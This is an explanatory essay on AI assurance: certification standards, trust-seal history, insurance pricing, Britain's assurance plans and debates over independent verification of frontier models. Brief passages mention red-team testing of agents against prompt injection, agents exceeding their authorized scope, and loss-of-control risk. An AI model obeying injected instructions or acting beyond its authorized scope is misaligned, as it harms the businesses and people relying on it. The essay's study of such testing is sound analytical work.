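### What the certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organization's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to manage AI. A certifier reads the organization's documents and checks whether it follows them, but does not systematically test how its AI products behave.

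A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certifiers. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes it as extra requirements intended to make bodies that certify AI management systems competent, consistent and reliable. The standard makes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate more trustworthy but does not expand what the certificate covers.

SOC 2 is older and concerns security more than AI. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes it as a framework that licensed accountants use to assess an organization's controls over its information systems. In October 2026, the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, opened a consultation on revising the criteria.

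AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines certification with insurance. For certification, the British standards body BSI audits a company's policies, processes and operational controls, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and adversarial testing shows how the agent behaves when someone tries to make it fail. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the voice AI company ElevenLabs went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. The scenarios copied documented failures, such as invented facts and prompt injection, in which text the agent reads contains instructions to misuse it.

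| | Documents | Controls | Behavior of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Yes, mainly management procedures | No |
| SOC 2 | Yes | Yes, mainly security | No |
| AIUC-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in simulations |

AIUC-1, the certificate that covers behavior, has a weaker check on its auditors than ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2. National accreditation bodies can assess ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, and the AICPA governs SOC 2, but AIUC both wrote AIUC-1 and accredits the auditors who apply it. AIUC gets more business when more certificates are issued, but it would have a good reason to be strict if it also had to bear part of the losses when a certified agent failed.

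Buyers have some influence over the AIUC-1 standard. KPMG, which had one of its own agents certified, says that more than 250 security leaders from large American companies belong to the consortium that helps shape it. These leaders presumably want certificates to be informative. But KPMG is joining the consortium too, so companies that hold certificates also help decide what the standard requires.

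In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The pairing makes sense, because an agent that behaves well in tests can still leak data if the company's computers are insecure. But "comprehensive" is the description used by the organizations selling the review, and as Desai warns, customers may mistake narrow findings for a broader endorsement.

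The offering includes retesting every quarter. If a serious fault appears at a random moment and each test misses it 30% of the time, yearly tests find it after about 11 months on average and quarterly tests after less than three. These figures apply only to faults the tests cover.

SOC 2 also shows how a respectable examination can lose its value. Many companies order a report because a contract requires one, and some auditors promise to make it fast and easy by working from templates. An experienced business partner will notice and may reject the report. In that case, one auditor told the Journal of Accountancy, "it's not worth the paper it's on". This check on quality works only when customers read the report and can recognize a good one.

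### The websites that bought trust seals

Consumers rarely read certificates closely. In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from organizations that vouched for their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the sites with seals deserved more trust. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

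| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

TRUSTe was the best-known certifier, but untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to hold its seal. A rational visitor who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site less. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

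Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection, in which the sites with the most to hide were the most eager to buy a seal. TRUSTe let them in because it relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. It charged up to $7,999 a year, earned nothing from a refusal, and revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from users but did not require any site to change anything. The quality of its members fell gradually. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 it certified in January 2006 did.

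TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to make changes first. This reply has some merit, because Edelman measured which sites held a seal, not whether the process had improved them, and some bad sites might have been worse without it. His measure also differed from TRUSTe's standard, which allowed a site to send hundreds of emails a week. He also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But a 12% refusal rate is weak evidence of quality unless TRUSTe was refusing the right applicants.

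BBBOnLine vetted applicants more strictly than TRUSTe. It required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory complaints record. Its members did better than average, though with so few sites, a result this good would occur by chance about 7% of the time. But applicants faced a backlog, few sites joined, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the privacy program to new applicants, while TRUSTe's seal survived.

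### Whether a certificate brings in customers

Unless a company needs a certificate to sell in the EU or gains protection from it in court, the certificate is worth paying for only if it persuades customers, investors or insurers.

The trust seals persuaded people. Edelman cites research on comparison shopping sites that found merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. He also points out that a website can measure the benefit by showing the seal to a random half of its visitors. Hundreds of sites, he adds, kept renewing their TRUSTe certificates. The renewals are indirect evidence, but better than a testimonial, because the sites were spending their own money.

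A seal that was more common among bad sites apparently still increased sales. This is also a problem for the claim that safety and commerce rest on the same evidence, because higher sales show only that customers believe a certificate. To show that certification rewards safety, a study would need to find that customers pay more for products certified by strict certifiers than for those certified by lenient ones.

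Much of the case for AI assurance comes from people with something to sell or promote. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* states that investors now require assurance evidence before investing and that procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. techUK is a technology trade body that helps run the British assurance program. Its account is plausible, since companies already demand SOC 2 reports from suppliers, but techUK does not say how many deals depended on an audit. KPMG lists the coding company Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey among the holders of AIUC-1 certificates. This suggests that successful companies consider the certificate worth having, but it is not evidence that the certificate made them successful.

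In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Miles Brundage predicts that demand for audits will grow without a legal mandate, because large companies will require them before buying AI for critical work and insurers will require them before writing policies. This is a forecast from a campaigner for audits, but vendors could easily test part of it. A company with a new certificate could include it in a random half of its sales proposals and compare how many customers sign.

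### How an insurer could price an audit

Akerlof suggested guarantees as one remedy for a market where buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, gave no such guarantee, and its terms forbade users to rely on its certificates. An insurer is much closer to a guarantor, because it loses money if it trusts a bad audit.

Kvist, one of AIUC's founders, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can insist on certain precautions. Suppose, for example, that one agent in ten is faulty, and that a faulty agent has a 20% chance of causing a $1 million claim in a year, while a sound one has a 1% chance. The insurer then expects to pay, on average, $29,000 a year in claims for an agent it knows nothing about.

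| | Chance the agent is faulty | Expected claims per year | Largest discount that pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 10% | $29,000 | – |
| Pass from an auditor who misses 30% of faults | 3.4% | $16,400 | $12,600 |
| Pass from an auditor who misses 90% of faults | 9.5% | $28,100 | $900 |

A vendor that pays $10,000 for the better audit could recover the money through a lower premium, while the worse audit would be a waste even at $1,000. Unlike most customers, an insurer with hundreds of clients can also learn which auditors are reliable by counting how many products each auditor passed that later led to claims.

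Insurers need claims to count, but Evercore ISI, a financial research firm, saw no insurance claims from language model errors when it examined the market, according to Reinsurance News. Lawsuits are more common. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that found AI-related suits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025. But patent and copyright claims made up 23% of the cases, and testing how an agent behaves reveals little about whether its maker infringed a patent.

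Test results cannot easily replace claims data. If ElevenLabs' 5,000 simulations covered six areas equally, each area had about 833 trials. Even with no failures, the 3/n rule would support only a failure rate below about 0.36% in each area. ElevenLabs says its platform runs more than three million agents. If each handled one call a day, that rate would allow 10,800 failures a day. The true figure should be much lower because most callers are not trying to break the agent, but an insurer would need to know how much lower.

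Shared models also make losses harder to predict. Car accidents are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict the total for a year quite well. But thousands of companies may use agents built on one model, and a bad update could cause losses at all of them in the same week. Certifying each agent does not remove that risk, and may hide it if the insurer treats the agents as independent risks.

### What insurers do now

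Many existing liability policies may cover losses from AI because they don't mention it. Insurers call this silent coverage and are moving to end it. Insurance Journal describes three standard exclusions that insurers can add to general or product liability policies to avoid covering harm from generative AI. They come from ISO, a business that drafts insurance wording and is unrelated to the standards body behind ISO/IEC 42001. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI, as well as from a failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

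Nobody quoted in the July 2026 article knew how many insurers were using the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected insurers to add some version to most lines of cover quickly, but to charge extra for the risk in others. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". The concern is fair, although brokers earn money by selling cover. When most office software contains some AI, a company with a broad exclusion may not know what its policy still covers.

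A blanket exclusion applies to careful and careless companies alike, so it gives neither a reason to buy an audit. AI-specific policies could reward the careful ones. ElevenLabs says it was the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1, and Coverager reports its claim that the test results enabled "leading insurers" to offer the cover. This is evidence that a certificate can help a company get insurance. Comparing premiums for similar products with and without certificates would show whether insurers also believe that certified agents are safer.

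Other insurers are entering the market without relying on certificates, at least publicly. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy that goes on sale on January 1, 2027, but the article mentions no certification requirement. The policy may cover money an agent sends to a fraudster, runaway usage charges, and claims of discrimination or injury. One trigger is an agent exceeding its authorized scope, so a customer will probably need good records of what it authorized. A controls audit could help even if Cowbell never asks for a certificate.

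### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

The UK government has tried to build the market from the supply side. Its September 2025 roadmap counts 524 AI assurance companies, employing an estimated 12,500 people. It projects that the market could grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035, or about 30% a year, if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. Independent third parties account for a relatively small part of this market. The figures also cover only what assurance companies sell, so they don't show whether assurance helps customers sell more of their own products.

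The roadmap considers three ways to improve audit quality: certifying or registering individual auditors, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It puts individuals first because the market is too young for the other two. Certifying a method too early could suggest a consensus that does not exist and make the method harder to change. This order is reasonable, but it will be slow to help buyers, who want to know about a product. The roadmap does not cover the certification of AI products.

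The government promised to set up a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills an auditor needs, and work out what information clients should share. It also announced a fund for new assurance methods worth £11 million, or about 1% of the market's value, and planned a first round for spring 2026.

According to techUK, by June 2026 the computing institute BCS was leading the consortium's work on the profession, the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute were handling measurement and innovation, and techUK was leading an industry advisory group. UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for organizations that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. This is useful groundwork, but accreditation will first strengthen a certificate that doesn't cover how AI systems behave.

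### What it costs a small company

A certificate costs a small vendor almost as much as a large one but brings in less. If an audit and the staff time to prepare for it cost $50,000, a vendor with 100 customers has to recover $500 from each, while a vendor with five has to recover $10,000. Insurance discounts don't make up the difference, because they shrink with the amount of risk. In the earlier example, a good audit justified a discount of $12,600 on $1 million of risk, so a company with a tenth of the risk would save only $1,260.

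The UK roadmap cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of technology products. It found that many companies opted out because of the cost, and that certification took six months to a year on average. An AI vendor might release several versions of its product in that time.

If only large vendors can afford a certificate, the system is unfair to small vendors and leaves the lemons problem partly unsolved, because customers who avoid uncertified products will avoid careful small vendors along with careless ones. Desai, whose firm sells audits, wants the requirements to match the risk so that smaller developers can take part. A light check could be enough for an agent that drafts replies for a person to approve, but not for one that makes payments.

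Small companies could also share the cost by building on a platform that has already paid for an audit. ElevenLabs' policy can cover agents that its customers deploy, so a small business may benefit from tests it could not afford itself. However, each customer gives its agent its own instructions and connects it to its own systems. If a dental clinic connects a booking agent to its patient records, the platform's certificate provides little information about that setup, and the clinic would still need someone to check it.

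## Arguments for and against verification as common ground for safety and innovation

Some supporters of independent verification say regulation cannot work without it, because a rule about what a model may do cannot be enforced if nobody outside the company can check compliance. Others want verification to replace much regulation, with licensed private bodies doing work that a government agency would otherwise do. Most published arguments in favor support only the claim that regulation needs verification, and several objections apply only to the claim that verification can replace regulation.

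Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* reports panelists' view that safety and innovation "are not a tradeoff", because independent evaluation makes AI systems more reliable and so speeds up development and adoption. Americans seem willing to accept a tradeoff if there is one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of respondents favored mandatory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down.

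### Agreeing on evidence before agreeing on risk

People can agree to gather evidence without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, which probably explains much of verification's political appeal. Fathom points to a bipartisan bill and three rival developers that support verification in some form. Anthropic argued in a 2024 essay on third-party testing that a good testing regime would give people and institutions more trust in AI.

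The evidence may or may not then bring people closer to agreement. Suppose one legislator thinks a new model has a 1% chance of a serious fault and another thinks 50%. They use the auditor from the earlier examples, who misses 30% of faulty systems and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones.

| | Optimist's estimate | Pessimist's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any audit | 1% | 50% | 49 points |
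| After one pass | 0.3% | 24% | 24 points |
| After one fail | 12% | 93% | 81 points |
| After fails from three independent audits | 97% | Over 99.9% | 3 points |

When a model passes an audit, an optimistic and a pessimistic legislator move closer together on how likely it is to be faulty, but a single fail moves them further apart. Both become more worried, but the optimist still thinks a false alarm is the most likely explanation, while the pessimist is nearly certain of a fault. Their views converge only after several independent results, and only if they agree on the auditor's error rates. An optimist who thinks the test fails half of all sound models will learn very little from it.

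Verification therefore works better as common ground if both sides agree in advance how to test the model and what happens if it fails. That is harder than agreeing to an audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology sees little agreement about which risks matter most or how they might arise, so the two legislators may not want the same test.

### Expertise and speed

Gillian Hadfield's case for regulatory markets starts from the premise that governments understand AI less well than the companies building it. Dean Ball calls his version "private governance" and likens it to bank supervision. The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts the premise, but argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that a government needs technical experts and independence from powerful firms to keep verifiers honest, and that a government with both would have much less reason to outsource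 verification.

This objection is right about the quality of the experts a government needs, but less convincing about how many it needs. In the earlier example of ten developers, yearly audits required the equivalent of 40 full-time auditors. An agency that repeated two of the ten audits each year would need only eight. Those eight would have to be at least as good as the auditors they were checking, and an agency paying government salaries may struggle to hire them.

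The speed of AI development is a better argument against detailed statutes than against regulation in general. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" and proposed a standards body modeled on the one that oversees American brokers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body.

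According to OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations, which Fathom summarizes, a model's performance depends heavily on the tools, memory and budget that an evaluator gives it. A fixed legal rule that required tests of the bare model would miss this effect, while a private verifier could change its procedure in weeks.

But a verifier that can quickly improve its methods can also quickly weaken them. To limit the damage, Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers decide which systems need independent verification and which risks justify intervention, and have verifiers apply those criteria. This division is sensible but will sometimes be hard to maintain. For example, choosing the score at which a model counts as dangerous determines how much risk the public bears, even though it looks like a technical decision.

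### Audits as ritual

The best-known general critique of auditing, *The Audit Society* (1997) by the accounting scholar Michael Power, predates these proposals. Power examined how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. He argued that auditors of complex organizations often check the systems of control rather than the work itself, so an audit can reassure people without producing much knowledge.

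Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. An organization may keep the audit separate from its real work, with one department producing tidy records while everyone else carries on as before. The implant maker PIP, which had a certified quality system, fits this description. Or people may change their work to produce whatever auditors can measure, as would happen if an AI company moved half its safety researchers from looking for unknown dangers to documenting known ones.

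Some supporters of verification share the worry. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* says its working group wants high-quality assurance "rather than performative compliance". Fathom insists that verifiers must test models with their own tools, not just confirm that a company does what it claims.

Direct testing is a good reply to the charge that audits are detached from the work, and it makes that charge testable. If auditors fail models with planted faults much more often than sound ones, the audit is more than a ritual. But direct testing does nothing about audits that take over the work, and it could make that problem worse, because strict tests give a company more reason to concentrate on the tested risks.

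### Audit-washing and ignored findings

Powerful organizations can use audits to appear accountable when they are not. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) calls this practice audit-washing, drawing on *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024). A company can do this even with an honest auditor, by commissioning an accurate audit of a minor risk and publicizing the result, or by commissioning one of a major risk and ignoring it.

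Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies published from 2018 to 2022 and reviewed audits by journalists, regulators, civil society, law firms and consultants. They found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Product recalls, redesigns, bans and changes in company policy were fairly uncommon.

The academic part of this finding deserves somewhat less weight, since a conference paper usually has no client to act on it and no authority to enforce it. Outside universities, as *Can AI be Accountable?* points out, audits often lead to significant sanctions. Its example is the fine that Britain's data protection regulator imposed on TikTok for misusing children's data. That regulator had the power to punish the company, which most auditors lack.

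More recent figures on frontier models are also discouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and coauthors, covers 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that may indicate a safety hazard | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
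| Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |
| Adverse findings with a documented effect on policy | 40 |
| Cases of binding policy action | 1 |

These figures probably overstate how often companies do nothing. The study counts a response only if the company documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding, so a developer that quietly retrained its model would count as not responding. Still, a regulator or customer can't rely on an undisclosed repair. Casper and his coauthors suggest formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up like those in the food, drug and finance industries, which would answer much of this objection.

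A finding also has to reach someone who can act on it. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that the law should not let confidentiality agreements between developers and assessors keep findings from regulators. This would do developers little harm, because a regulator can read a confidential report without publishing it.

### What an audit does not ask

An auditor checks whether a system meets a standard, not whether anyone should build it, and a good audit result can make people forget the second question. For example, a city might want software to predict which parents will neglect their children. An auditor can measure whether the predictions are equally accurate for rich and poor families, but this does not settle whether the city should be scoring parents at all.

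Birhane and colleagues also argue that some of AI's effects on society are not suited to auditing. Diakopoulos explains that some become visible only over a long period. If students gradually stop learning to write because a chatbot does it for them, a two-month audit of the chatbot is unlikely to show the decline.

A legislature can require verification and still ban some uses outright. But lawmakers have limited time, and a bill that requires an audit is easier to pass than one that forbids a product. It is therefore plausible that audit requirements crowd out stricter laws, though nobody appears to have measured how often this has happened.

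Some proposals would offer developers legal protection in return for being verified, which makes it easier to overlook who is responsible for harm. In NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards*, some commenters doubted that developers and other AI companies should have such protection from claims over harm their systems cause. A number of them were more favorable to protecting researchers, and perhaps some auditors, who test systems in good faith. The distinction makes sense because protecting testers produces more information about dangers.

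### Early standards and fixed costs

Critics who worry about innovation say that standards written too early may lock in the wrong practices. Speaking in support of verification at Fathom's briefing, Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce said that companies respond quickly to incentives and will very likely achieve safety if someone can clearly define it. His remark also supports the critics' concern, because companies may pursue a wrong definition just as quickly.

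The best reply is to separate the duty to have an assessment from the standard for passing it. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* accepts that there is not yet an authoritative standard for judging whether a developer's precautions are adequate. It argues that the law should require assessments anyway and leave minimum criteria to later rulemaking. Early assessments would then supply evidence for developing the standard. This approach works if the assessments lead to reports and repairs, but fining a developer for missing a standard that nobody had written would be unfair.

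Another objection to verification is that its fixed costs weigh most heavily on small companies. Anthropic's 2024 essay proposed addressing this by limiting tests to the systems trained with the most computing power and keeping the burden low enough not to disadvantage small companies.

The European think tank interface counters that the few companies that train the largest models can easily afford an assessment, while start-ups that build products on those models take a serious legal and reputational risk if the models have not been independently checked. A carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up usually has to accept a large AI company's terms. If 500 start-ups each spent $10,000 checking the same model, together they would spend $5 million, five times the price of one $1 million audit.

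They would not save the whole amount, however. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, users and setting that the verifier examined. The same model may draft emails in one company and screen job applicants in another, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent check.

### If nobody knows how to make the model safe

The most radical objection is that the strongest AI models cannot yet be made safe. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that building superhuman AI with present methods will cause human extinction, and calls for an international halt. On this view, audits cannot help much because nobody understands a superhuman mind as well as engineers understand the bridges that inspectors certify.

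The arithmetic supports them if their premise is right. If 990 of 1,000 systems were fatally flawed, the usual auditor would pass 297 of those and about 10 sound ones. A system that passed would still have a 97% chance of being flawed. Releasing a dangerous system on that basis would be unreasonable, but a certificate might persuade someone to do it.

But an audit can also justify a refusal. Someone who already considers a model fatally flawed doesn't need the auditor's opinion, but a skeptical legislator might. In the earlier table, three independent failed audits raised the optimist's estimate from 1% to 97%. A halt would also need verification, because each country would want proof that the others weren't secretly training a forbidden model.

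The strength of this reply depends on what the law does when the evidence is inconclusive. Inconclusive evidence favors release if a developer may release a model unless an auditor finds a fault, but it favors refusal if the developer must first show that the model is safe. Under the second rule, the auditor can honestly report that nobody knows whether it is. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would let government block or deter deployment if an outside assessment found an unacceptable risk, according to Fathom, whereas OpenAI's would give government only an advisory role. Because Anthropic's version still requires someone to find the risk, it would not satisfy critics who think the most dangerous faults are the ones nobody can detect.

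### Disputed conditions for a good assessment

Most participants in this debate agree that the flaws in a bad assessment are more serious than they appear. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in September 2026 that a poorly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential ways risks arise and the harms that affect people most. Three days later, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calling for independence, several evaluators with different expertise, and openness about methods, access and findings. Few people oppose these conditions in principle, but there is disagreement about what the conditions require.

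Evaluators' independence is the most contested issue. The AI Evaluator Forum says AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed rules, for overlooking recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be considering a well-paid job with the company while writing the report. The paper also objects that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

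A waiting period and wider disclosure would close most of these gaps. He also complains that a company can punish an unwelcome report by refusing access next time, which is much harder to fix through rules for evaluators. A legal right of access and funding from outside the companies would help. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small and vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund them.

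Auditors' independence can conflict with their access to information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most outside evaluators have not been able to examine developers' live internal systems, which makes internal safeguards hard to judge. It also notes that on-site evaluation is common in nuclear power. Kalkar and colleagues share Lilian Edwards's fear that companies will capture the evaluators who work inside them. Birhane and colleagues classify auditors who have a contract with the company they audit as "internal", including those whom the EU's Digital Services Act calls independent. Auditors without a contract are freer, but usually struggle to get the information they need.

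The number of evaluators matters less than how their results are combined. If two auditors each miss 30% of faults independently, and a system must pass both audits, together they miss only 9%. If it must pass only one, they miss 51%. Fathom regards the choice between a single verifier and a competitive market as open, but a market without a rule for conflicting results could easily do worse than one good verifier.

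People also disagree about scope. Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control, and voluntary for other harms to people and property. Kalkar and colleagues object that current designs concentrate on frontier models and neglect everyday harms from AI in use. Several of them work for evaluation organizations that could gain from a broader market. But faulty software that wrongly refuses someone a loan harms that person whether or not the underlying model can help make a weapon.

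### When verification replaces other rules

Few people openly argue that verification should replace regulation altogether. Even Fathom wants government to set the safety outcomes. The Center for American Progress (2023) held that trustworthy AI would require direct government regulation, including a federal privacy law and new antitrust laws for technology companies. An audit cannot replace these laws, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its privacy policy but cannot give users legal rights they don't already have.

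Partial replacement is more realistic, and happens when a law relies on customers to demand careful verification or reduces a developer's liability once a verifier has approved it. Weil explains why customer demand may not be enough. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a century-old American certifier, is paid by the manufacturers whose products it tests, yet people trust its mark. In his view, this works because the buyer of an electric heater is usually the person a faulty one would burn. If an AI model attacks a company's computers, the victim may have no connection with the developer or its customers.

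This objection directly challenges the claim that safety and commerce can rest on the same evidence. A business buying an invoice-processing agent will pay for proof that the agent doesn't send money to the wrong account. It has much less reason to pay for proof that the underlying model can't help a stranger break into a hospital. The shared evidence is therefore likely to be good for risks the customer bears but thin for risks to other people.

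Weil would therefore require developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would hire the experts, charge more for risks they could not assess, and lose money if they were too lenient. Developers would stay liable for harm, while the government would set the minimum coverage and make sure insurers could pay claims.

An insurer's financial incentive to require precautions is limited by the most its policy would pay. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the policy pays at most $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected claim is only $10 million. A precaution that costs $50 million and halves the risk would prevent $500 million in expected damage but save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

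Weil acknowledges this limit. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and would hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. He would keep targeted public oversight for the risks that premiums do not reflect.
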